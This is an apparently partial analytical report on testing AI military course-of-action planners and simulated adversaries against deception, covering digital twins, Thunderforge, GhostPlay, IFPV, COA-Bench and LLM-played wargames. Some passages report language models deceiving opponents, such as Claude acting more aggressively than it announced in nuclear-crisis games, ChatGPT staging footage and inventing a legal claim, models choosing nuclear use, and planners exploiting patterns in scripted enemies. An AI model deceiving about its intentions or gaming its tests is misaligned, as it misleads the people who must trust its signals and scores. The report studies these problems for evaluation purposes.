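Small leaks between the records can invalidate a test. Route-finding software that reads the true record may steer the reserve around enemy units that nobody has detected. The simulator may also pass a language model an object's name from the scenario file, such as "decoy_tank_3". In both cases the planner seems to recognize the deception because the simulator gave it information it should not have had.

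Before deployment, testers write the true record themselves, so they know where the decoys are. A staff in the middle of a war doesn't have that record for the enemy. The best it can do is run each plan against several versions of the truth that fit the reports. The following success rates are invented:

| What is true in the simulation | Reserve goes north | Reserve stays in the centre |
|---|---|---|
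| The enemy attacks from the north in every run | 90% | 70% |
| The enemy attacks from the south in every run | 20% | 60% |
| The enemy attacks from the north in 59% of runs | 61% | 66% |

A twin that loads the intelligence picture as is produces the first row, and the planner sends the reserve north. Running the simulation more times only makes the 90% more precise. The third row uses the probability from the earlier example, in which three sensors agreed but one set of decoys could have fooled them all, and with that probability the better plan is to wait.

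The 59% rests on a guess about how often the enemy uses decoys, so the break-even point may be more useful to a commander. If p is the chance of a northern attack, going north succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) and waiting succeeds with probability 0.7p + 0.6(1 − p). Going north is therefore the better choice only when p is above 2/3. The commander can ask whether the evidence justifies being more than 67% sure of a northern attack, which is easier to debate than a single score.

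Besides recording the beliefs, the simulation must reproduce how people act on them. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November that the fog of war, even for US forces, "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he suggested AI personas of commanders and operators as one possible answer. He was speaking about wargames in general, not AI planners, but a planner's rehearsal also needs a way to represent the fog of war.

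### Turning a plan into simulator orders

Translating a plan into instructions for the simulator gets less attention than the simulator itself, but it can determine the result. Suppose the second course of action reads, "Hold the reserve in the centre and commit it when the main attack is clear." Any staff officer would understand this, but a simulator can't run it until someone specifies how many enemy vehicles make a main attack, whose reports count, how long to wait for confirmation, which road to take, and what the reserve should do if the radio fails.

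The planner supplied none of these details, so the translator fills them in. One translator might commit the reserve at the first report of ten tanks. The decoys would then draw it north, and its chance of stopping a southern attack would fall from 60% to about 20%. Another translator might wait until two different kinds of sensor agree, and the reserve would stay put. The same plan would look easy to deceive in the first test and hard in the second, because the score depends on the translator's guess about when to commit the reserve.

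COA-GPT largely avoided this problem because it gave each unit a single order, written almost in the game's own terms. But this also meant that no plan could tell a unit to wait and see, which a commander who suspects a decoy often wants to do.

Newer tools accept freer language. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *GenWar Sim* page describes a system that connects language models to AFSIM so that people without simulation training can use it. AFCEA reports that the system can return results in about a minute. The laboratory's Andrew Mara told Breaking Defense (2025) that the simulator forces the AI to obey the laws of physics, so it can't land 16 aircraft on the moon. This check is useful for catching impossible moves, such as a convoy driving across a lake, but it won't catch a planner that guesses wrong and commits a reserve on the first report, because that is physically possible.

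The US Army has run into a related difficulty with the current version of COA-GPT, which it took to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, considers it a major scientific hurdle to communicate intent clearly to machines across a scattered team, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory's response includes an interface that lets leaders draw on a shared map. An arrow on the map shows where a unit should go, but not when it should go or on what evidence.

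Public descriptions of these tools give no error rate for translating plans into simulator orders. Testers could still limit the effect of translation errors by listing every value the translator added and rerunning the plans with other reasonable values. If changing a value alters the ranking of the plans, the planner or the commander should specify that value in the plan. A second reader who hasn't seen the original plan could also translate the simulator orders back into plain language, and comparing the two versions would expose many of the additions.

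### Three designs and how much of each exists

Published research covers parts of this loop, but the designs fall well short of a twin of a whole force for rehearsing an AI planner's courses of action. In *Digital Twins* (2025), Graham Long of the defence company Thales and Jan Hodicky of NATO's Allied Command Transformation propose one of the closest designs, which would feed live data into aggregate-level simulation. This type of simulation represents a company or battalion as a single block instead of modelling every vehicle.

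They built something much smaller, a twin of one small four-rotor drone, with an AI model of its flight and battery trained on data from the real aircraft. They connected it to a network of simulations through an established military standard. The real battery sent richer data than the standard's format had room for, so the team had to extend the format. They used the set-up to compare real and simulated flight and battery behaviour, but the paper gives no performance figures.

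Digital twins of whole units are still only a proposal. In one hypothetical exercise, a twin of each platoon would send an update on morale, mobility and consumption to a twin of the brigade every 30 seconds. If an unexpected drone appeared over a supply hub, the software would split the affected platoon's twin into twins of individual vehicles that report once a second, then merge them again later. In another hypothetical case, planners would run hundreds of simulations overnight to study supply routes. Long and Hodicky describe twins at every level as immature for this kind of simulation. Like any military twin, these would get live data only from friendly units, and no sensor measures even those units' morale directly.

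The US Army's Redstone Test Center has built a more complete twin for the narrower job of testing the equipment that warns a helicopter crew of missiles, radars and lasers and helps them respond. Testers can't fire real missiles at a crewed helicopter, so they use a hybrid twin, which joins real hardware to simulated parts. O’Connor, LeSueur and Boren (2021) describe it in *Distributed LVC Based Testing Using a Hybrid Digital Twin*. They considered five versions, from one with simulated sensors and software on a laptop to one inside a real aircraft, and chose the middle one, in which a pilot sits in a cockpit simulator. The decision-aid computer and the ultraviolet missile-warning sensors are real, and projectors show the sensors an approaching missile. The radar and laser warning receivers are simulated.

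The choice of which parts to simulate affects what the twin could reveal about deception. The real missile sensors have to interpret an image, so a misleading image could in principle fool them. The simulated radar receiver gets a message stating whether the enemy radar is searching, tracking or targeting, so it has no signal to interpret. If a transmitter only imitated a tracking radar, the test designers would choose its label, and the test couldn't show whether a real receiver would be fooled.

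The Redstone team integrated and tested the system. They reported a delay of less than one millisecond between facilities about three miles apart, short enough for the sensors and the cockpit to work together. They gave no figures for how well the equipment protected the aircraft, and flight trials to validate the findings were still to come. The twin receives updates over the life of the programme, not in real time, so it would fail the stricter definition that Giberna and colleagues use.

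The third design is only a proposal. *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems* (Zurn and Arndt, 2023) describes a hybrid twin for a hypothetical electronic-warfare receiver that learns to recognise enemy radars. Existing receivers compare each signal with a fixed table and do badly when the signal isn't in it. A learning receiver may cope better, but it must be retrained and retested each time the threats change, for as long as it is in service.

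The architecture sends the same radio signals, whether recorded, generated by hardware or wholly digital, to either a digital copy of the receiver or the real receiver. Engineers would train one learning component at a time on the digital copy, which can run faster than real time. They would then check it on the real hardware, which is limited to real time, and test the full system in both forms. The same approach would suit AI planners, because software can try thousands of plans overnight and a live exercise can check a few of them.

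Zurn and Arndt acknowledge that the analogue circuits at the front of the receiver are so hard to model that the digital copy may have to skip them. The AI would then train on cleaner signals than it will meet in service. The design also includes a generator of new radar signals outside the known range. This would test how the receiver handles unfamiliar signals, but a deceptive signal may be dangerous because it looks familiar.

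| Design | Built | Only proposed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Hodicky | Twin of one small drone, joined to a simulation network | Live twins of platoons, battalions and brigades | Flight and battery behaviour compared, no figures given |
| O’Connor and colleagues | Helicopter warning system with real and simulated parts | Flight trials, more real sensors, several aircraft | Delay under one millisecond |
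| Zurn and Arndt | Nothing | Twin for training and testing a learning receiver | Nothing |

None of the three includes a test of an AI planner or reports a trial of deception. Twins were also rare in US weapons testing when these designs appeared. Zurn and Arndt cite a 2022 memo from the Pentagon's operational test office, which found that about 7% of the programmes it oversaw had built or planned a twin. None had used one for operational testing, the stage at which troops try a system under realistic conditions.

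### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

Thunderforge is the best-known US attempt to connect language-model agents to military simulators. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) lists the main parts as Scale AI's agents, Lattice software from the defence company Anduril and language models from Microsoft. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

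Thunderforge is meant to use a loop similar to the one described above. Several agents act as digital staff officers, each reviewing a plan from the perspective of a different military field, and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed. The system is also meant to query internal databases, run military simulations and work with SAFE-SiM, a simulation architecture from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes these details from an *IEEE Spectrum* article. According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, the agents simulate wargames and then "refine proposed courses of action". Scale AI adds that Anduril is building the language-model capability into Lattice's modelling and simulation software.

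A simulator can catch errors that other agents might miss when they criticize a plan. One example in the *IEEE Spectrum* article is a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator that models coastlines would catch this error even if another language model missed it. It is less certain that a simulator helps against deception. If the agents and the simulator both take enemy positions from the same databases, the simulator will confirm a plan based on enemy decoys. It is unclear from public accounts whether Thunderforge keeps a true state separate from each side's believed state, or how it turns the agents' plans into simulator orders.

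Indo-Pacific Command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* excerpts an interview with Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources. He said the next phase of the command's Pacific Sentry exercise would combine existing reasoning models with Thunderforge's simulation and assessment of courses of action. This officially confirms that staff were to use the system against a simulated enemy, but it includes no results.

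The main published result, a 36% gain in planning speed, comes from the seller, Scale AI. Its eBook advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by that amount. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook, reports a narrower result. In a test by an unnamed defence research organisation, planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. On this account, the figure doesn't cover drafting or rehearsing plans. Neither page gives the number of teams, the task or how quality was judged.

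Even a perfect version of that trial would not measure resistance to deception, because a team that accepts a false report can finish its analysis 36% sooner and then send the reserve to the wrong flank sooner. The Air Force claims that WarMatrix shortened the development of wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%, but that figure doesn't measure resistance to deception either. Faster scenario-building could help indirectly if the staff used the time saved to rehearse against more possible versions of the real situation.

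Scale AI's policy paper *Agentic Warfare* concedes that AI wargaming has produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide procurement. It recommends that every major wargame using AI compare staffs with and without the tools. It proposes measuring planning speed, the quality of courses of action, the identification of risks and performance under pressure. Deception isn't among these measures, although the paper also calls for operational red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail.

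### What Ender's Foundry is meant to do

The Pentagon's simulation project is Ender's Foundry, one of seven priority AI projects in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Its only public description is one sentence about speeding up "AI-enabled simulation capabilities" and "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" to stay ahead of adversaries who use AI. The strategy doesn't define the two loops, but they are probably meant to carry simulation results to the developers who build military systems and the forces that use them, and to bring experience from both back into the simulations. That would be valuable for work on deception, because a new kind of decoy seen in the field could appear in rehearsals within days.

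How much of this exists is unclear. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* noted in January that the newly disclosed projects were described only briefly and broadly. The strategy required monthly progress reports inside the department and a first demonstration by a user within six months. Kane and Chaudhry reported that this July deadline was missed.

The unclassified strategy also says the department will measure speed of deployment, operational cycle time, use of the systems and effect on the mission. It states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A project leader under those instructions has a strong reason to show that a simulation runs quickly and that many people use it. Separate records of truth and belief are easy to postpone because they are slow to build and would make many plans score worse.

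## How the enemy is simulated

Keeping separate records of truth and belief lets a simulation represent a deception, but the simulated adversary still has to decide to deceive. In the example of the armoured reserve, it chooses to park rubber tanks in the north, watches whether the reserve moves, and picks the moment to attack in the south. Four kinds of simulated adversary are common, and switching from one to another can change a plan's score by tens of percentage points.

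| Simulated adversary | How it chooses moves | Whether it can deceive | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Follows rules that someone wrote before the test | Only with tricks the author wrote in | Reactions the author did not foresee |
| Learned or game-theoretic opponent | Repeats what won in simulated games, or calculates a strategy that is hard to exploit | Yes, if the simulator hides information and offers deceptive moves | Anything the simulator leaves out |
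| Language model playing a state | Writes a move from a prompt and its training | Yes, including lies about its intentions | Factual and physical detail, and often a real leader's temperament |
| Human red team | Uses experience and judgement | Yes, in ways no designer planned | Large numbers of repeat games |

### Fixed scripts

A script might have enemy units hold a crossing and fire on anything within range, which is roughly what the enemy did in the COA-GPT trial. Scripts take little work to write and run the same way every time, so testers can put two planners against the same enemy or repeat an earlier test after a software update.

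A scripted enemy can use deception if the script's author includes it. For example, the script might have the enemy put out rubber decoy tanks at two in the morning and attack in the south at six. The author also decides whether false reports appear at random or where they would do the most harm. But the scripted attack will go ahead in the south at six even if the defender's reserve is waiting there. A real attacker would probably delay, bring up more decoys or switch to the north.

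A planner can also learn patterns in the script. Suppose the scripted enemy always puts its decoys on the flank it won't attack. After a few hundred rounds of revision, the planner may treat tanks that never fire as proof that the attack is coming on the other flank, and its score will be close to perfect. A real enemy who worked this out would leave real tanks idle in the north until the reserve had gone south, then attack with them.

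### Opponents that learn by playing

A learned opponent finds its own tactics by playing the simulation many times and repeating what works. GhostPlay, a research project of the German armed forces, trains both sides this way. Whenever the attackers find a successful tactic, the defenders learn to counter it, and the attackers must find another. *Are You REDy?*, an article funded by the same research programme, describes a GhostPlay study of drone swarms attacking the Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun vehicle. The study ran about 1.8 million simulated scenarios in three and a half weeks. Against an automated Gepard, a swarm that flew low and slow succeeded in four out of ten missions. When the drones learned to divide the work among themselves, they succeeded in eight out of ten.

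A defender who had tested only against the simpler swarm would have expected to stop six attacks in ten, but would have stopped two. Nobody had programmed the drones to call in larger missiles to clear the way, but they learned to do this when they could not destroy a radar on a tall mast without heavy losses. These results are for a simulated robot swarm, not an AI planner.

The GhostPlay drones used terrain to hide, but the article doesn't report that they planted a false belief. A learned opponent can plant one only if the simulator hides some information from the other side and allows moves that exploit this. The board game Stratego does both, because each player sees where the enemy's pieces are but not what they are, and so can advance a weak piece as if it were a strong one. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica report, describes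 an AI called Ataraxos that beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws. It had played 163 million games against itself, and it used a separate neural network to estimate what the hidden pieces were.

Ataraxos trained on the exact rules of the game it would play, but no military simulator matches a real battle that closely. For example, a critique in the Naval Review examines a study in which learning agents controlled both a frigate escorting a tanker and the fast attack craft trying to intercept them. Both sides' tactics improved with practice, but the frigate seemed to have no missiles, only a gun and some short-range weapons. Tactics that the attack craft learned against such a ship may fail against one that carries missiles.

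Game-theoretic opponents are designed to play a strategy that the other side can't exploit, even after working out how it operates. This often means mixing moves at random in calculated proportions, as in Kuhle's model of scouting and decoys. The US Marine Corps has organised a test of an opponent built on such techniques. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, describes a competition in which service members, government civilians and contractors play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot. The scenarios involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Officials say the AI generates and adapts courses of action during the game rather than following a fixed playbook.

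The Mindgame tournament was due to start on 1 December 2026 and run until 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. If the AI always commanded the stronger fleet, a high win rate would be hard to interpret. Marine Corps University, whose online platform hosts the games, avoids this problem in a separate tournament by using mirrored matches, in which each player takes both sides. The Mindgame announcement doesn't mention mirrored matches, decoys or feints. Win rates alone also won't show whether the AI deceived anyone.

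### Searching for the enemy's best reply

Testers can make a simulated enemy tougher without training it. They generate several enemy plans and use the one that is worst for the planner. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tried this in a small benchmark called COA-Bench. A course of action in COA-Bench is a chain of actions with optional branches, such as a reconnaissance that leads to either a strike or a withdrawal. The software scores each one on its effectiveness e, cost c and risk r:

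q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r.

Blue's advantage over Red is then

(q_blue − q_red + 2) / 4,

so 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good.

Vidra and colleagues generated 50 artificial scenarios, ranging from attacks on air defences to a humanitarian evacuation, and kept Blue's plan fixed in each. Against a single random Red plan, Blue's average advantage was 0.516, and Blue won 46 of 50 simple simulated battles. When Red drew eight plans and used the highest-scoring one, Blue's average advantage fell to 0.485 and it won 41. Doubling Red's draws from one to two lowered Blue's advantage by 0.018, but doubling them from eight to 16 lowered it by only 0.006.

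They also tried to improve Blue's side with a council of agents. Five agents each proposed a plan, and other agents challenged the plans with possible Red responses. A judge then picked the best two plans, had them revised, and chose between them. The advantage rose to 0.509, but Blue still won only 41 battles.

Red's "best response" does not depend on what Blue does, because neither formula has a term for how one plan affects the other. A feint that lures Blue out of position therefore does not raise Red's score. The experiment also used randomly sampled plans, so COA-Bench demonstrates a way to test planners but gives no evidence about a real AI planner.

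Vidra and colleagues found a bug that could also occur in tests of deception. The benchmark had a setting for how a scenario was framed, but the software stored it as a label and never used it, so the first test showed that changing it had exactly zero effect on the plans. Similarly, if a false report were in a scenario file but never reached the planner, the planner would look impossible to deceive.

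### IFPV, a planner and its opponents

In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a language-model planner and an opponent that predicts what the planner's aircraft will do next. They also ran plans from other language models against several opponents, so their results show how much a score depends on the simulated enemy.

The planning system receives a mission in ordinary language and a description of the battlefield. An agent called Pathfinder proposes several routes to the target. Analyst quickly simulates each route and estimates its chance of success, its losses and its duration. Planner turns the results into timed actions for bombers, which have to destroy an enemy command centre, and fighters, which escort them and suppress the air defences. A rule-based Validator checks limits such as ammunition and timing, and sends faulty plans back for repair.

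The battles take place in ACTS, a two-dimensional simulator in which anti-aircraft units, missile zones and air patrols protect the command centre. For a weapon with maximum range R, the chance of hitting a target at distance d is

p = p_base × [α + β(1 − d/R)], where α + β = 1,

and zero beyond R. With p_base = 0.5 and α = 0.6 (values chosen here for illustration), the weapon hits half the time at point-blank range and 30% of the time at the edge of its range. When a fighter attacks an air-defence unit, the unit fires more slowly and less accurately for a while, which gives the bombers a chance to get through. A battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds.

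Three kinds of opponent defend the command centre. One follows fixed rules, one is the general language model GLM-5, and one uses a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop. Huang and colleagues made the world model by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on flight paths recorded in the simulator. Training penalised errors about bombers and other high-value units more heavily than errors about ordinary ones. The world-model opponent makes the counter-move that the model rates as most probable given the battle so far. The attacker does not change its plan during the battle.

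Huang and colleagues mainly measure the mission success rate, the share of runs in which the plan destroys the command centre. They also measure aircraft losses, ammunition use, and the distance between the planned path and the one flown. They combine these measures into a score that rises with success and falls as the other three increase. They rate opponents by suppression rate, which is 100% minus the success rate.

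Against the world-model opponent, IFPV's own plans succeeded in 61% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each managed 49%, GLM-5 13% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 3%. The plans from three of these models also faced the other two opponents, with these success rates:

| Who wrote the plans | Setting | Fixed rules | GLM-5 as enemy | World model as enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
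| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4% | 33% | 1% |

In the easy setting, Gemini's plans looked flawless against one enemy but failed more than half the time against another. GLM-5 never defended better than the fixed rules and usually did much worse. The choice of enemy can also reverse a ranking. In the easy setting, Qwen's plans did better than DeepSeek's against GLM-5 but far worse against the other two enemies.

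### How well the IFPV figures hold up

Some of these percentages seem to come from very few runs. The appendix specifies 100 repetitions, but 100 runs can't produce 53.33%, which appears several times. In the rows where Qwen's plans faced GLM-5, every average is a multiple of one third, which suggests only three runs. Gemini's 100% is consistent with 12 runs. GLM-5 probably was a weak enemy, since that result recurs across rows, but the exact figures and the reversed ranking are uncertain.

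The 12-point lead over Gemini is also uncertain. Gemini's figures are consistent with 75 runs in each setting and IFPV's with 50 or 100, which would give the lead a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The margin would be wider if the runs came from only a few distinct plans, and Huang and colleagues don't say how many plans there were.

The paper's most prominent claim, a 19.4% improvement in mission success, comes from a different test, which used the opponent with fixed rules. Plans from a single language-model call succeeded 72% of the time, and plans from the full set of agents succeeded 86% of the time. According to the abstract, the world-model opponent also raised the average suppression rate by 31.8% over a rule-based one, but the results for the different plan writers show a rise of about 8%, and a separate test on seven plans shows about 39%.

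The test on seven plans includes the paper's only result about decoys. Huang and colleagues trained another version of the world model with ordinary training, without the extra weight on bombers. Plan 1 succeeded in 62% of runs against an opponent with no world model and in 90% against an opponent using this version, so prediction seemed to make the defender worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys may have misled the world model. This is plausible, because IFPV's plans often use one aircraft to draw the defenders' attention while the bombers take a safer route. The simulator's description lists no dummy aircraft, so the "decoys" were probably real fighters carrying out a feint.

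The results don't establish that explanation. Plan 3's success rate moved the other way, from 84% to 50%, and the average over all seven plans hardly changed (71% with no world model, 70% with the ordinary one). Every success rate for the ordinary version is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten runs per plan. A plan with a true success rate of 62% would succeed in at least nine of ten runs about 6% of the time, so one such result among seven plans isn't remarkable. The paper doesn't report removing the distracting aircraft to see whether the effect disappeared, which would have tested the explanation directly.

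The averages show that good prediction isn't enough for a good defence. The ordinary world model predicted aircraft positions with an average error of 0.31 units on a map 260 units wide, yet it defended no better than fixed rules. The version with extra weight on bombers cut the average success rate of the plans to 60%. That remedy probably depends on the simulator's data, which include each aircraft's type. A real air-defence crew would have to work out which radar track was the bomber, and an attacker would try to mislead them about it.

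A case study ranks seven plans, apparently the same ones, in three ways. A language model and human experts ranked them from their descriptions, and the simulator ranked them by running them against the world-model opponent:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 | Plan 6 | Plan 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's rank | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Experts' rank | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
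| Simulation rank | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Success rate in the separate test | 53% | 53% | 53% | 60% | 67% | 60% | 73% |

Plan 7 has the highest success rate but the worst simulation rank, with a comment that it "failed under concentrated opponent fire". The ranking may use the combined score, which also counts losses, but the paper gives no weights for that score. Heavy losses also wouldn't explain why the plan with the most successes is described as having "failed". If both tables number the plans in the same way, success rate and simulation rank are almost unrelated.

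Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With n plans, and d the difference between a plan's two ranks, it is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

The squared differences between the language model's ranking and the simulation's add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/336, or about 0.82. The experts' ranking differs from the simulation's only in swapping Plans 1 and 6, so the correlation is 1 − 12/336, or about 0.96.

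The results suggest that the language model ranked the seven plans better than chance, since a random order would agree with the simulation this well only about 2% of the time, but seven plans are far too few to show that the experts did better than the model. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.97 for the language model and from about 0.77 to 0.99 for the experts. Both correlations are measured against a simulation that nobody has compared with field data.

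IFPV's planner was not tested against false information. It starts with the true positions, types and ammunition of both sides, and the opponent also works from the true state of the battle. Huang and colleagues list deception detection as future work for the opponent. The 61% success rate therefore measures how well plans work against a defender that reacts. This is a harder test than COA-GPT's scripted opponent, but neither test includes deception.

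### Language models playing a state

A crisis between governments involves too many possible moves to script, from a protest at the United Nations to a faked news clip. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025 to see whether a language model could play the enemy in such a crisis. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance. ChatGPT 4.0, which was well behind the best models by then, played Russia.

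In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. NATO has to decide whether the platform is a civilian project or a military encroachment. ChatGPT's prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for the Putin regime. It also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, ChatGPT had to weigh these factors and return one national decision, which a gamemaster checked only for obvious errors. The game ran for five turns, which Wolfe says lasted about 24 hours in total in one place and about 24 hours each in another.

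When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT responded with armed coastguard ships, a protest to the UN Security Council, a ban on exports of Arctic crude, covert underwater operations, and staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited a 1974 maritime convention as the legal basis. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the convention does not provide for such zones.

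Some of these moves are deceptive, and nobody scripted them. But the game doesn't show whether they would have deceived anyone. The attachés argued about how to answer the false legal claim and whether to hold back after the staged footage, but they don't seem to have believed either. An invented law is also hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. In the first turn, ChatGPT offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. A tester who uses a language model to deceive a planner needs a record of which false statements were deliberate, because otherwise the model's factual errors will count as deception.

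Four outside specialists on Russia reviewed the moves afterwards. Their feedback and the attachés' described ChatGPT's Russia as coherent from turn to turn and realistic in its use of ambiguity, but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and one specialist called it logical and measured, which the Kremlin often isn't. Participants also noticed that it raised the pressure in much the same steps whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and didn't describe Putin's personal style, fear of humiliation or taste for brinkmanship. No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so the game can't show whether people would have done better.

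The restraint in the George Mason game may have come from its set-up more than from language models in general. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set three newer models against each other as rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The models, rules and instructions all differed from those in the George Mason game, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But given such different results, a tester can't assume that a language model will play the enemy either cautiously or recklessly.

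Payne also measured deception in a way that tests of planners could copy. In each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announcements 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini's matched half the time. Claude was reliable at low levels of escalation, but once the crisis turned nuclear, 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent who had learned to trust it early on would have been wrong to do so when the stakes were highest. The false signals concerned intentions rather than the positions of units, and a mismatch can also reflect inconsistency instead of deception. The players were general language models, and no AI planner took part in the games.

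*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared people with language models that are now long out of date, using a wargame with two moves and 21 possible actions. An early version of the study had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, while language models simulated the same players in separate games. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the actions. The remaining differences were systematic and depended on the model used. The models stood in for the experts, not the enemy, so a tester checking a simulated Russian or Chinese staff in the same way would need a similar number of Russian or Chinese officers willing to play.

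Language models seem to be weaker enemies in tactical contests. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that in German simulations of battles between uncrewed fleets, tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. That fits GLM-5's poor defence in the IFPV tests. Armed forces are still interested in using language models as the enemy. *From Strategy to Code*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes a trial that assessed how well they could run one side of a military wargame by themselves, as well as judge rules and write scenarios.

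### Human red teams

A human red team plays the enemy and tries to win, and it can use tricks that the test's designers never considered. At Zhurihe, for example, Red used decoy guns. A scripted enemy would have done this only if the script's author had thought of it beforehand.

The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise that cost $250 million, took more than two years to prepare and involved over 13,500 people. According to *Are You REDy?*, the Red commander, Paul Van Riper, won major victories in the opening hours with asymmetric tactics. The command in charge then reset the exercise and imposed strict limits on Red so that Blue would succeed, which meant that a Blue victory was no longer evidence that Blue's ideas worked.

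Limits like these are easier to overlook in software. A developer whose planner loses to one simulated adversary can switch to a weaker one and still truthfully report that the planner beat an AI opponent. In the IFPV tests, replacing the world model with GLM-5 would have raised Gemini's score in the easy setting from 48% to 100%. A buyer should ask which adversaries the developer tried and whether the reported result was against the hardest one.

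Human teams are expensive, and Wolfe notes that they depend on which experts are available and on those experts' biases. They also play few games, so a planner can do well by luck. One that wins half its games on average will still win all three games in one three-game series out of eight. Testers can partly get around these limits by scripting a deception that worked for a human team. They can then run the script thousands of times against each new version of the planner, varying the timing and the number of decoys, while the human team looks for a new trick.

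## How planners are tested on missing and false information

To find out which missing or false facts harm a planner's decisions, testers first give it a scenario with all the facts intact and record its plan. They then give it the same scenario with degraded information, removing some facts or replacing them with false ones, and compare the two plans. This design is simpler than a game against a clever enemy, where too much changes from one game to the next to show which piece of information caused a loss.

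Testers have to compare intact and degraded versions of the same scenario because scenarios differ in difficulty. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as tactical commanders. With no information missing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities. That difference of 0.14 is larger than the 0.10 that Claude lost when 40% of the text was removed, so comparing intact open-terrain battles with degraded urban ones would mostly measure the effect of terrain. A language model also writes different plans from the same prompt, so testers need several intact runs to learn how much the score varies when the input doesn't change.

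When a planner lacks information, some of the drop in its success rate may be unavoidable. In a hypothetical example, a planner with all the facts succeeds 90% of the time. Without a report that a bridge has fallen, the best possible plan succeeds 70% of the time, and this planner's plan succeeds 60% of the time. Of the 30 points lost, 20 come from the missing report and 10 from how the planner handled its absence. If testers publish only the total, readers can't tell how much of the loss the planner could have avoided. To find the 70% figure, testers need a reference plan from someone who saw only the degraded information, such as an experienced officer.

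### Four kinds of degraded information

Suppose the intact scenario includes a true report that the eastern bridge is standing and will carry 60-tonne tanks. Testers can degrade it in four ways:

| Kind | What the planner receives | What a good planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nothing about the bridge | Notices the gap and sends someone to look, or plans to manage without the bridge |
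| Random error | "The eastern brigde will carry 60-kilogram tanks" | Corrects the slip, or queries it |
| Contradictory reports | One report that the bridge stands and another that it has fallen | Weighs the sources and checks before relying on either |
| Consistent false story | A photograph, a radio intercept and a prisoner who all indicate that the bridge has fallen | Asks whether one enemy effort could have produced all three |

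A planner's success with one kind of bad information is weak evidence that it can handle the others. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming* (2024), Chen and Chu used GPT-4 as an adviser in a commercial wargame in which an aircraft had to strike a command building. They misspelled words, added strings of nonsense and changed nautical miles to millimetres. GPT-4 inferred the intended meaning, partly from the range of a Patriot missile, and gave much the same advice as before. Chen and Chu call this "complete resilience" to hostile inputs, but they showed only two altered messages in one scenario, and typing errors are noise rather than deception. GPT-4 could correct the millimetres because the figure was absurd, whereas an enemy trying to mislead it would choose a plausible one.

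A false story is hardest to detect from the reports alone when it is consistent, because the reports don't contradict each other. Every report may even be true. *Lying with Truths* (2026) and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) both describe language models that reached false conclusions from a selection of true items, in roughly the way a feint misleads a commander.

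### WARBENCH

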